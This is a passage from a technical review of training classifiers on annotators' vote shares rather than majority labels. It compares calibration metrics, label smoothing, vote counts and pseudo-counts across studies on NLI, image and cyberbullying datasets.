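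| Model's output | Voted-label ECE | True-label ECE | Per-class distributional ECE | Brier score | Log score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| (0.62, 0.13, 0.25) | 0.38 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

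The Brier and log scores are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that if the label is a random draw from the annotator distribution, only a forecast of that exact distribution gets the best expected score. True-label ECE is weaker because it also gives the best score to some wrong forecasts, such as the swapped one. Under voted-label ECE, the exact distribution does not get the best score.

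The two proper scores, KL divergence and the Brier score, treat small probabilities differently. Suppose a class has 13% of the votes and a model cuts its prediction for that class from 0.01 to 0.001. That adds 0.30 to the KL divergence but only about 0.002 to the Brier score, leaving aside where the freed probability goes. A few very confident mistakes can therefore dominate an average KL divergence. Soft-label models also minimize KL divergence in training, which gives them an advantage on it even on new items. Kohli reports the Brier score and entropy correlation alongside it partly for that reason.

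Baan and colleagues propose total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between prediction and vote shares. It is easy to interpret: a value of 0.12 means that 12% of the probability is on the wrong classes. They call it a proper scoring rule, but this is true only when the full annotator distribution is known. With a single vote per item, the output (1, 0, 0) has an expected distance of 0.38 on the 62/25/13 items, which is better than the 0.54 for the exact distribution. The expected Brier score is lowest for the exact distribution even with a single vote per item.

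Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard measure. Kurniawan and colleagues compared six measures on data with annotator disagreement and recommended a different one, soft micro F1, which adapts the F1 score.

### Calibrated without knowing which items are contested

A second problem arises when items don't all have the same split, as they do in that example. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that gives each person in a group a 0.6 probability of cancer. If 60% of the group have cancer, the classifier is calibrated. But if everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, 0.6 is badly wrong for every member.

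The same thing can happen with votes. Take a two-class test set in which half the items are unanimous and half split 60 to 40:

| Top-class probability on unanimous items | On contested items | True-label ECE | Entropy correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | undefined | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model in the top row outputs 0.8 for every item. It is perfectly calibrated because 0.8 is the average vote share, but a moderator can't use it to identify contested items. Its per-class distributional ECE is also zero. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that a model can minimize ECE by always predicting the overall label frequencies. The network that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained on shuffled vote distributions came close to doing this. Its accuracy was near chance, yet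 its ECE was 0.029, lower than the 0.070 of the network trained on majority labels.

Entropy correlation is the correlation, across the test set, between the entropy of the model's prediction for each item and the entropy of the annotators' votes on it. A high value means that the model is more uncertain where people disagree more, which calibration does not measure. Kohli uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to linear, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh use the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the ranking of the items.

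Entropy correlation alone is as incomplete as ECE. The model in the middle row ranks the items perfectly but is far too confident on the contested ones, so its Brier score is slightly worse than the constant model's. The correlation also ignores which classes the uncertainty falls on, so it doesn't penalize a model that splits its probability between entailment and contradiction when annotators are split between entailment and neutral.

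Baan and colleagues (2022) recommend measuring errors item by item. Besides total variation distance, they calculate the model's entropy minus the entropy of the votes. The sign of this difference shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on that item. They also count how often the model ranks the classes in the same order as the votes, which is a stricter test than accuracy. To set a realistic target, they draw 20 of each item's 100 votes and treat the resulting shares as a classifier's predictions. The distribution of errors from these samples shows what a very good model might achieve. These errors are slightly too low, because the 20 votes are among the 100 they are compared with.

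### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell items apart, and it is possible to separate the two:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Kohli adapts this classical formula to vote shares. For each class, sort the items into bins by the probability the model gives that class. Then calculate three quantities and add each one up over the classes:

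- Reliability is the average squared gap between the mean prediction and the mean vote share in a bin. Despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between a bin's mean vote share and the mean over the whole test set. Higher is better.
- Uncertainty is the average squared gap between each item's vote share and the mean over the whole test set. It doesn't depend on the model.

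In the two-class example, uncertainty is 0.08. The constant model has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.08. The model that ranks items correctly but is overconfident has the full resolution of 0.08 and a reliability error of 0.09. The exact model also has the full resolution but no reliability error, so its score is zero. The formula is only approximate for real predictions, which vary within each bin. Kohli's three terms add up to within about 0.003 of the reported scores.

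Kohli describes the uncertainty term as irreducible human disagreement, but it measures how much the vote shares vary between items. If every item splits 62/25/13, the term is zero, however much the annotators disagree. An irreducible part appears only when the reference is a single drawn vote instead of the vote shares. The expected Brier score of even a perfect model is then

1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²)

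on each item, or 0.54 for a 62/25/13 split. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide this single-label score into a calibration loss, a grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The grouping loss comes from giving the same output to items with different annotator distributions, and it corresponds to uncertainty minus resolution in Kohli's version. Ordinary datasets allow only a lower bound on it, because the true probabilities are unknown. With many votes per item, researchers can estimate it directly.

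A model can also have high resolution without recognizing contested items, although Kohli equates the two. A model that always gives 0.8 to the correct majority class and 0.1 to each of the other two is equally uncertain about every item, so its uncertainty can't be used to identify the contested ones. Its resolution is still high because its bins separate the items on which a class is popular from those on which it isn't. This explains why Kohli's models trained with label smoothing, which moves the same share of probability off every majority label, have substantial resolution instead of the near-zero value implied by the paper's description. Entropy correlation measures more directly whether a model recognizes disagreement.

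### Brier scores from different papers

Raw Brier scores are rarely comparable between papers because papers define the score differently. The formula above sums the squared errors over all classes. Leznik's two-class version counts the error for only one class, which halves the result. Averaging over three classes instead of summing would turn the 0.21 in the earlier table into 0.07.

The choice of reference makes a bigger difference. If the reference is the share of votes among m annotators drawn at random, the expected score is

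(Brier score against the annotator distribution) + (1 − Σ pₖ²) / m

When a model outputs the exact annotator distribution on items with a 62/25/13 split, its expected squared error against the observed vote shares, summed over classes, is 0.54 with one vote per item, 0.11 with five and 0.005 with 100. This error comes from sampling a limited number of votes. It adds the same expected amount to every model's score, so it doesn't favour one model over another within a study. Between studies, it can be larger than any real difference in model quality.

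Three papers state the same Brier score formula, with vote shares as the reference, but report very different scores on ChaosNLI. Kohli reports 0.08 to 0.12, Dogah's *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 0.14 to 0.32, and Tao and colleagues report 0.51 to 0.74. The models and test items differ, but probably not enough to explain a fivefold gap. Scoring against single drawn votes instead would add 0.42 on an item that splits 70 to 30, which is about the difference between Kohli's lowest score and Tao and colleagues' lowest. Tao and colleagues may therefore have scored against drawn votes, despite the formula they state.

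### When the majority label is the right reference

Baan, Fernández and colleagues note that a predicted probability can mean either the share of people who would choose a label or the chance that the model's answer is right. A question-answering system that should stay silent when it is likely to be wrong needs the second meaning. So does a classifier trained on what they call prescriptive data, where the guidelines impose one consistent view and any remaining disagreement is therefore error.

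A single decision can also depend on a vote, as when a platform removes a comment if most of a five-person panel finds it abusive. A model that forecasts the panel's verdict should be calibrated to the majority label. With a large panel and a 62/25/13 split, the first class almost always wins, so 0.99 is a better forecast of the verdict than 0.62. The platform needs one verdict even when a comment is ambiguous, so voted-label ECE matters there too. This is a counterexample to Tao and colleagues' claim that voted-label ECE matters only where labels are unambiguous, where they say the two kinds of ECE agree anyway.

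A model's predicted vote shares can be used to forecast panel verdicts only if they are accurate for each comment. If 60% of people find a comment abusive, a five-person panel has a 0.68 chance of calling it abusive, as calculated earlier. But if the model outputs 0.6 for a mixture of comments, half of which 90% of people find abusive and half only 30%, panels will call 58% of them abusive, not 68%. The model is then calibrated to individual votes but not to panel verdicts, so a platform that acts on verdicts has to test the verdict forecasts separately.

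The Brier and log scores, with the majority label as the target, are an alternative to ECE here. They are strictly proper for the panel's verdict too, and a constant forecast of the overall frequencies can't get the best score when the verdicts are predictable from the text. Where a system needs both kinds of probability, Baan, Fernández and colleagues advise against taking them from one output. They would keep the classifier's distribution for human disagreement and estimate the chance of a model error by other means, such as a second model trained to predict the classifier's mistakes.

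## What a model learns from real votes that softened majority labels cannot teach

Replacing a majority label with a soft label from annotators' votes makes the target less extreme, which by itself discourages overconfidence, and makes it vary between items according to how people voted. If only the first change matters, the votes add nothing beyond the majority label, because a formula can soften a hard label without them.

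### Label smoothing

The usual formula is label smoothing, which mixes the hard label with a uniform distribution over the K classes:

tₖ = (1 − α) × hₖ + α / K

Here hₖ is 1 for the majority class and 0 for the others, and α sets the strength of the smoothing. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, credits the method to Szegedy and colleagues (2016) and gives 0.1 as a typical strength. With three classes and α = 0.3, an item whose majority label is entailment gets the target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With α = 0.1, the target is about (0.93, 0.03, 0.03). This matches the expected soft label in the earlier example of random clicks, so smoothing is equivalent to adding careless votes to a unanimous item.

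Label smoothing gives an item whose votes split 62/25/13 the same target as one on which all annotators agree. With three classes and α = 0.3, that target is 0.8 for the majority label, here entailment. If the model already predicts 0.62 for entailment on the contested item, the gradient on the entailment logit is 0.62 − 0.8 = −0.18, which raises the prediction above the vote share. If the model predicts 0.95 on the unanimous item, the gradient is 0.95 − 0.8 = +0.15, which lowers the prediction further below the vote share of 1.

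A smoothed model's uncertainty still varies between items, because some majority labels are harder to predict than others. If training on hard labels would lead a model towards a probability of π for a class, smoothing leads it towards (1 − α)π + α/K, where α is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of classes. Smoothing therefore pulls every prediction towards the uniform distribution by the same proportion. With two classes, this doesn't change the ranking of items by uncertainty, and with three it should change it little. In theory, smoothing can correct a model's average confidence but can't improve its ability to pick out contested items.

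### Kohli's comparison on NLI

Kohli tested this with DeBERTa-v3-base on ChaosNLI, using 2,179 training items with 100 votes each. The comparison covers hard labels, five strengths of smoothing and soft labels, with five random seeds for each. These are the average results on the test items:

| Training target | Accuracy | Voted-label ECE | Brier score | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
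| Hard labels | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.118 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.05 | 76.5% | 0.047 | 0.109 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 76.2% | 0.049 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 77.4% | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft labels | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.079 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

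Entropy correlation separates the methods most clearly. Uma and colleagues proposed this metric in 2020, according to *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). It is 0.643 with soft labels and between 0.446 and 0.489 with smoothing, which is no better than with hard labels. The difference between soft labels and smoothing is significant at every smoothing strength after correction for multiple comparisons, and rescaling the logits after training does not remove it. With smoothing, the correlation declines slightly at high strengths, which the argument above does not explain, since it predicts almost no change. As a possible cause, Kohli cites Xia and colleagues (2025), who found that smoothing suppresses the top logit more for correct predictions, making them look more like errors.

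Smoothing does much better on KL divergence. The best strength lowers it from 0.226 to 0.175, which is 57% of the improvement that soft labels achieve, and the figure for the Brier score is 59%. Softer targets alone therefore account for more than half of the gain on these two measures. This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who concluded in 2022 that NLI models can capture human disagreement through smoothing and temperature scaling, without extra annotation. As Kohli points out, they relied mainly on measures of overall distance between distributions, where smoothing does well.

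Voted-label ECE is worse with soft labels (0.098) than with hard labels (0.036), as expected on a test set where annotators often disagree. Soft labels and smoothing at α = 0.3 give almost the same voted-label ECE, although their entropy correlations differ by 0.18.

### Clear and contested items

Kohli also divided the test items into three groups of about 155 by the entropy of their votes. The KL divergences were:

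| Training target | Least contested third | Middle third | Most contested third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft labels | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing works better than soft labels on the most contested items, where the votes are closest to uniform, but it more than doubles the error on the clearest items. A developer could avoid this trade-off by smoothing only the contested items, but would first need votes to identify them.

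No single smoothing strength does well on both clear and contested items. This is better evidence that smoothing ignores differences between items than the constant error of 0.177 that Kohli cites at α = 0.3. That constancy is probably a coincidence, because error rises on the clear items and falls on the contested ones as smoothing gets heavier, and the two meet near 0.3.

The decomposition of the Brier score shows how much of the gain depends on differences between items:

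| Training target | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.033 | 0.160 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.161 |
| Soft labels | 0.005 | 0.171 |

Compared with hard labels, soft labels from real votes improve reliability by 0.028 and resolution by 0.011. Smoothing the majority labels achieves three quarters of the reliability gain but almost none of the resolution gain. Real votes therefore have a clear advantage in resolution, but resolution accounts for only about a quarter of the total improvement in the Brier score. Most of the improvement comes from better average confidence.

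### Other votes, encoders and data splits

The soft-label model trains on the same kind of data that Kohli uses to score it, which could give it an unfair advantage. To check this, Kohli trained on 80 votes per item and scored the models on the other 20. Entropy correlation was 0.577 for soft labels, 0.425 for hard labels and at most 0.417 for the two smoothing strengths tested. KL divergence was 0.171 for soft labels and 0.212 for the better smoothing run. Both KL figures are about 0.04 higher than in the main experiment, roughly the increase expected from the extra sampling noise of using 20 reference votes instead of 100.

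ChaosNLI publishes only vote counts, so what Kohli calls a test on held-out annotators can only hold out votes. The same people may have contributed to both parts. The test makes it unlikely that the model is exploiting chance patterns in particular votes, but the model may still have learned the habits of one annotator pool.

The advantage was larger with RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter encoder that had also been trained on NLI data. Entropy correlation was 0.615 with soft labels, 0.351 to 0.366 with smoothing and 0.353 with hard labels. When Kohli repeated the comparison with a DeBERTa model that had no prior NLI training, soft labels gave 0.497 and smoothing at most 0.322. Soft labels still had the advantage, but their correlation fell to about that of the hard-label model with NLI training. Prior NLI training therefore seems to help a model recognize contested items about as much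 as the votes do. Soft labels beat the best smoothing run on KL divergence, Brier score and entropy correlation in all nine combinations of three seeds and three data splits.

### Evidence from photographs and cyberbullying comments

On the CIFAR-10H photographs, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a similar pattern with an image network trained from scratch. Entropy correlation was 0.391 with soft labels, 0.290 with majority labels and 0.212 with label smoothing. Smoothing still improved KL divergence almost half as much as soft labels did.

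They also tried mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels for training. Mixup had the highest accuracy (88.2%, against 86.9% for soft labels) and a slightly better Brier score (0.150 against 0.155), but an entropy correlation of only 0.250. A method that uses no vote shares can therefore beat soft labels on accuracy and Brier score while being much worse at ranking items by disagreement.

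The results on cyberbullying are less favourable to real votes. In addition to ordinary smoothing, Bisharat and colleagues tested SORD, which spreads probability around the majority grade according to distance on the severity scale. A comment with the label "mild" gets more probability on "moderate" than on "severe". The Brier scores before any calibration were:

- majority labels: 0.294
- label smoothing, α = 0.1: 0.271
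- SORD: 0.167
- soft labels: 0.155

SORD uses only the majority label, yet it achieves about 90% of the soft-label improvement. On an ordered scale, people who disagree tend to choose neighbouring grades, so a fixed rule can largely predict which grades the minority chose. NLI labels have no order that a rule could use as easily.

Soft labels also did not help identify contested comments. The rank correlation between model confidence and annotator disagreement was 0.117 for a model trained on vote shares and 0.116 for one trained on majority labels. The entropy of the model's prediction scored 0.54 as a detector of contested comments, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

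This contradicts a general claim that models learn from votes which items are contested. Bisharat and colleagues, unlike ChaosNLI, measured disagreement from five votes or fewer, which is noisy, but noise in the reference would shrink a real gap between two models, not remove it entirely. Training on only five votes doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, since Kohli's model reached 0.588 with five votes per item. The comments themselves are a more likely cause. Annotators disagreed on 96% of them, so there were few clear cases to contrast with the contested ones, and the text may reveal little about how strongly people will disagree.

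### Corrected labels and soft targets

Collecting more votes can also change the majority label, so when a model trained on new soft labels outperforms one trained on the original labels, some of the gain may come from corrected labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (May 2026) separate the effect of corrected labels from that of soft labels.

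They collected about six new annotations per image for 3,045 handwritten digits from MNIST and 2,484 computer-generated images that blend two digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". The main soft label gives "unsure" half the weight of "yes". The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the blended ones.

The control is a third target, the new majority label in hard form. Moving from the original label to the new majority label measures the benefit of correction. Moving from the new majority label to the soft label measures the benefit of the soft target, because both have the same top class. Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on each target with six seeds and scored accuracy against the new majority labels. The table gives the range of gains across the three networks, in percentage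 points:

| Test images | Gain from corrected labels | Gain from soft targets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, annotators divided | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Blended digits, annotators unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Blended digits, annotators divided | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the labels matters most on blended digits where the annotators agree, because many of those images originally had a label that no annotator chose. Soft targets help in every row, even where correction does almost nothing. On the MNIST images, however, the gains were statistically significant only for the two stronger networks, on items where the annotators disagreed. The test set has fewer than 100 blended digits with unanimous votes, so one image changes accuracy on that group by more than a percentage point.

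The effects of correcting and softening labels are harder to separate for the blended digits, because their original labels were already probability distributions generated by another model. Switching to the new majority label both corrects the target and replaces a soft label with a hard one, so correction alone may help more than the table suggests.

Soft targets had a larger effect on the predicted distributions. On divided MNIST images, the strongest network had a KL divergence of 2.21 when trained on the original labels, 1.66 on the new majority labels and 0.67 on soft labels. On divided blended digits, the figures were 1.61, 0.91 and 0.48, so correcting the labels reduced the divergence more than softening them did. On unanimous images, this network's KL divergence was almost the same with soft labels as with new majority labels.

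The model-generated labels are soft and differ between images, but they do not come from human votes. The confidence of networks trained on them barely correlated with the share of annotators who were unsure. In one network the correlation was −0.10, compared with −0.38 for new majority labels and −0.72 for human soft labels. Varying the softness of targets is therefore not enough to teach a network where people are unsure if the variation is unrelated to human judgement. These correlations describe the networks' behaviour late in training, so they are weaker evidence than Kohli's results on unseen items.

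Pavlovic and colleagues did not test label smoothing, so their second step combines the effect of softer targets with that of item-specific votes. Kohli's design separates the two. It also rules out label correction as an explanation, because the hard, smoothed and soft targets all come from the same 100 votes. But because smoothing also relied on those votes, it was not the "zero-cost" alternative that Kohli describes. A cheaper dataset would take its majority from about five votes, which can be badly wrong, as on the NLI item about the woman wearing headphones. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that results from small networks on digits carry over to language.

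### Effects on accuracy

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* points out that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still score them against hard labels. Soft labels may help even on that test, because they reduce noise in the training signal near the boundary between classes. If annotators split 51 to 49, one changed vote can reverse the majority label or leave a tie, but it barely changes the soft label.

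Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) reported early gains of this kind for a fine-tuned BERT model in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*. They built soft labels from annotators' confidence ratings and tested on items where the annotators were confident and, when there were several, agreed. With soft labels, macro-F1, the average F1 score over the classes, rose from 73.1 to 73.7 on tweets about vaccines and from 69.0 to 71.1 on articles debunking disinformation. Label smoothing lowered macro-F1 slightly on the articles and by more than four points on the tweets. Unlike in Kohli's results, soft labels also roughly halved voted-label ECE, which makes sense because the majority label is seldom in doubt in these test sets. Wu and colleagues caution that scores varied widely between folds.

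Ohman and Koufakou (2026) obtained mixed results with soft labels in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*. Three annotators labelled each of 1,677 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three of eight emotions, and a BERT model predicted a separate probability for each emotion. Replacing hard labels with soft ones lowered macro-F1 from 61.6 to 58.9 but improved cross-entropy against the vote shares from 0.681 to 0.577. Weighting the votes by how intense the annotators judged each emotion to be raised macro-F1 to 60.7 and lowered cross-entropy further, to 0.548.

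The lower F1 score is weak evidence against soft labels. The study used one random seed and had no test set separate from the validation data that Ohman and Koufakou used to choose checkpoints and decision thresholds. One annotator labelled only 184 sentences, so the average sentence had about two contributors. The hard labels are also unusual because they mark an emotion as present if any annotator chose it. A soft-label model might correctly predict 0.33 for an emotion that one annotator in three selected, but the F1 score treats that emotion as fully present. The soft-label models therefore needed a low decision threshold. The best threshold was 0.10, the lowest value tried, so an even lower one might have reduced the gap.

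The table compares scores on hard-label tests in percent. The ranges for Kohli cover the five smoothing strengths.

| Study and data | Measure | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, DeBERTa with NLI training | Accuracy | 76.9 | 76.2–77.5 | 77.8 |
| Kohli, RoBERTa-large | Accuracy | 74.7 | 74.7–75.2 | 78.4 |
| Kohli, DeBERTa without NLI training | Accuracy | 68.4 | 67.3–69.6 | 73.9 |
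| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, photographs | Accuracy | 85.7 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Bisharat and colleagues, cyberbullying | Macro-F1 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, vaccine tweets | Macro-F1 | 73.1 | 68.8 | 73.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, disinformation | Macro-F1 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| Ohman and Koufakou, emotions | Macro-F1 | 61.6 | not tested | 58.9 |

Soft labels beat hard labels in seven of the eight rows, but several of the differences are too small to rely on. The 0.9-point gain in the first row amounts to about four test items and is not statistically significant. In Kohli's repeated data splits with the same model, soft labels had higher accuracy than the best smoothing run in only two of nine combinations. SORD nearly matches soft labels on cyberbullying, with a macro-F1 of 69.5, so some of these gains don't require votes.

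The two large gains, of 3.7 and 5.5 points, come from the encoders that did worse with hard labels on the same 2,179 items. Smoothing improved these encoders by at most 1.2 points, so softer targets alone don't explain the gains. Soft labels may improve accuracy most when a model still has much to learn about the task and few items to learn it from.

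## How many annotators are needed and how votes become a target

Most text datasets have fewer than ten votes per item, so their soft labels are rough estimates of the annotator distribution. Their accuracy depends on the number of votes and the method used to turn votes into a target.

### Sampling error

Suppose m annotators, drawn independently from the pool, vote on an item whose true shares are p₁ to p_K. The observed share of class k is correct on average and has a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/m. The true shares add up to 1, so summing the variances over the classes gives

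expected squared error = (1 − Σ pₖ²) / m

For a 60/40 split, the expected squared error of the vote shares, summed over both classes, is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/n = 0.48/n with n votes. That is 0.096 with five votes and 0.0048 with 100. The observed share of the larger class is typically off by about 0.22 with five votes and 0.05 with 100, and halving this error takes four times as many votes.

Five annotators can divide in six ways on such an item:

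| Votes for the 60% class | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 26% | 35% | 23% | 8% | 1% |

The majority label is wrong in the last three columns, which together account for about 32% of cases. All five annotators agree in about 9% of cases, making the item look uncontested. With three annotators, all of them agree in 28% of cases.

The formula assumes that every vote is an independent draw from the same pool, which isn't quite true even of SNLI. As Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues explain in *More Labels or Cases?* (2024), one worker wrote each statement to fit a given class and four others then labelled it, so one of the five votes is the writer's intended class. Adding votes also can't correct for a pool of annotators that differs from the people whose judgements matter.

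Errors in the targets harm a model less than these figures suggest because they average zero and are independent between items. A model that gives similar texts similar outputs in effect pools the votes on those texts.

### How much three, ten or twenty votes achieve

Kohli tested this by training the same encoder on the same 2,179 NLI items with random subsets of their 100 votes, using five model seeds and five subsets for each. The percentages below are the share of the improvement from hard labels to full soft labels that was achieved with each number of votes. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment on DICES-990, the chatbot safety dataset, where the full soft label has 58 votes.

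| Votes per item | NLI: KL divergence | NLI: entropy correlation | DICES-990: KL divergence | DICES-990: entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

On NLI, KL divergence was 0.232 with hard labels, 0.154 with soft labels from three votes and 0.135 with soft labels from 100. The hard labels were the majority of all 100 votes, so the model learned more about the annotator distribution from three votes kept as a soft label than from 100 votes reduced to a single class. Soft labels from three votes also outperformed the best label smoothing run on both measures.

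The exact thresholds are less certain than the general pattern. Ten votes achieved between 65% and 80% of the entropy-correlation gain, depending on the model seed. With RoBERTa-large, twenty votes achieved only 78% of it, compared with 89% in the table. Kohli calls the DICES-990 result exploratory because the dataset differs from ChaosNLI in several ways at once. It has two classes and only 990 items, 83.5% of them unsafe by majority vote, and the encoder had not previously been trained on a safety task.

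Validation always used all 100 votes per item. In the three-vote NLI runs, the training set contained 6,537 votes and the validation set 46,700. A project with only three votes per item for both training and validation would have to choose its checkpoints using noisier scores, and might get worse results than those in the table.

### Why the two measures level off at different points

Kohli explains the gap by arguing that KL divergence depends mostly on the majority class, whose share a few votes estimate well, while entropy depends on the whole distribution, including small classes that need more votes. This may partly explain the gap, but it is almost as large on DICES-990 (28 points with three votes, against 30 on NLI), which has only two classes. The minority share there is 1 minus the majority share, so there are no extra small classes to estimate.

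A more general explanation is that much of the KL gain comes from correcting the model's average confidence, which needs few votes per item because all the votes in the training set contribute. Entropy correlation depends only on differences between items, and a few votes give a poor estimate of how contested any one item is. Kohli found that the entropy of a three-vote label has a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 votes on the same item, rising to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with twenty. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found a similar range for the polarization of an item's votes, where estimates improved only marginally beyond 20 annotators.

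Label smoothing achieved 57% of the KL gain. Three votes achieve about 56% of the remaining KL gain, ten achieve 79% and twenty 86%. Smoothing did not improve entropy correlation, and the same numbers of votes achieve 51%, 74% and 89% of the gain on that measure. The similar percentages suggest that both measures need about the same number of votes for the part of the gain that depends on differences between items. However, this is a rough calculation that combines two sets of runs, so the close match may be partly luck.

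With three votes per item, the trained model's entropy correlation on new items was 0.569, higher than the labels' 0.44, because of the pooling effect.

### Raw shares and pseudo-counts

Using raw vote shares assumes that annotators are equally competent and rarely make mistakes. That seems reasonable for ChaosNLI, which screened its annotators. *Distributed NLI* (2021) reports a check of 100 items for labels that would be wrong in almost any scenario. Only four items had more than ten such labels out of 100, and none had more than 16. In a dataset with five votes per item, however, one mistake changes a vote share by 0.2.

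Small samples also produce false zeros. A class that 13% of annotators would choose gets no votes from a panel of five about half the time, and training then pushes the model's predicted probability for that class towards zero. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that sampled hard labels slightly outperformed soft labels on sparsely labelled photographs, but sampled labels have the same zeros.

Pseudo-counts remove the zeros by adding a small number a to every class before dividing. If cₖ annotators chose class k, the target is

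tₖ = (cₖ + a) / (m + K × a)

Adding a = 1/3 to each of the three class counts before normalizing turns a vote of three entailment and two neutral into (0.56, 0.39, 0.06) instead of (0.6, 0.4, 0). This is the same as applying label smoothing to the soft label with a strength of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of votes. The strength falls from 1/4 with three votes to 1/11 with ten and about 1/100 with 100.

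The method assumes that all classes are equally plausible before anyone votes. This makes targets more accurate on contested items but less accurate on clear ones. With five votes and a = 1/3, the expected squared error on a 60/40/0 item falls from 0.096 to 0.072, while on an item where everyone would agree, it rises from 0 to 0.019. A dataset made up mostly of clear items could therefore get worse targets.

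ChaosNLI, with its contested items, is a favourable case. Kohli's results there were:

| Votes per item | Pseudo-count per class | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0.160 | 0.552 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.159 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.209 | 0.525 |
| 10 | none | 0.150 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 0.137 | 0.617 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.608 |
| 100 | none | 0.136 | 0.640 |

With ten votes and a pseudo-count of 1/3, KL divergence is almost the same as with 100 raw votes. The rise in entropy correlation was not statistically significant. These runs used a single model seed, and with that seed ten raw votes did worse than their five-seed average (0.150 against 0.144), so the benefit is probably smaller in general. A pseudo-count of 1 clearly hurts with three votes, because it then makes up half of the target.

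### Stated confidence and second choices

Another way to get more from a few annotators is to ask each for more than a label. Wu and colleagues used confidence ratings, rescaled to run from 0.6 to 1, and second choices where annotators gave them. Each annotator's confidence becomes the probability of their first choice, and the second choice gets the rest. If there is no second choice, the rest is spread evenly over the other classes. The final target is the average of these distributions over annotators.

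Suppose two people label a tweet as pro-vaccine in a task with four classes. One is 70% confident and gives "hesitant" as a second choice, and the other is 85% confident and gives no second choice. The target is then 0.775 for pro-vaccine, 0.175 for hesitant and 0.025 for each of the other two classes. A raw soft label, based only on the votes, would put all the probability on pro-vaccine.

An optional further step adjusts each annotator's confidence according to how often they agree with others. It first treats the four classes as equally likely, which turns a stated confidence of 0.7 into a probability of 0.44. If the annotator chooses this label 80% of the time when it seems right and 10% of the time when it seems wrong, the probability then rises to 0.86. If there are too few shared items to estimate these rates, the stated confidence is left unchanged.

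The macro-F1 scores were:

| Training target | Vaccine tweets | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, no confidence | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Soft labels, no confidence | 71.0 | 68.2 |
| Hard labels, votes weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| Soft labels from confidence | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| Soft labels from confidence and second choices | 74.5 | not available |
| The same, adjusted for agreement | 75.2 | 70.4 |

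The disinformation dataset has no second choices, so it has no score in the fifth row, and its adjustment in the last row uses confidence alone. On the tweets, confidence ratings improved hard labels about as much as soft ones (2.9 and 2.7 points), so much of their benefit comes from picking a better winning label. The later steps make only small differences, given how widely scores on this data varied between folds. Wu and colleagues also tried several confidence scales and kept the one that gave the best classification, which probably inflates the results a little.

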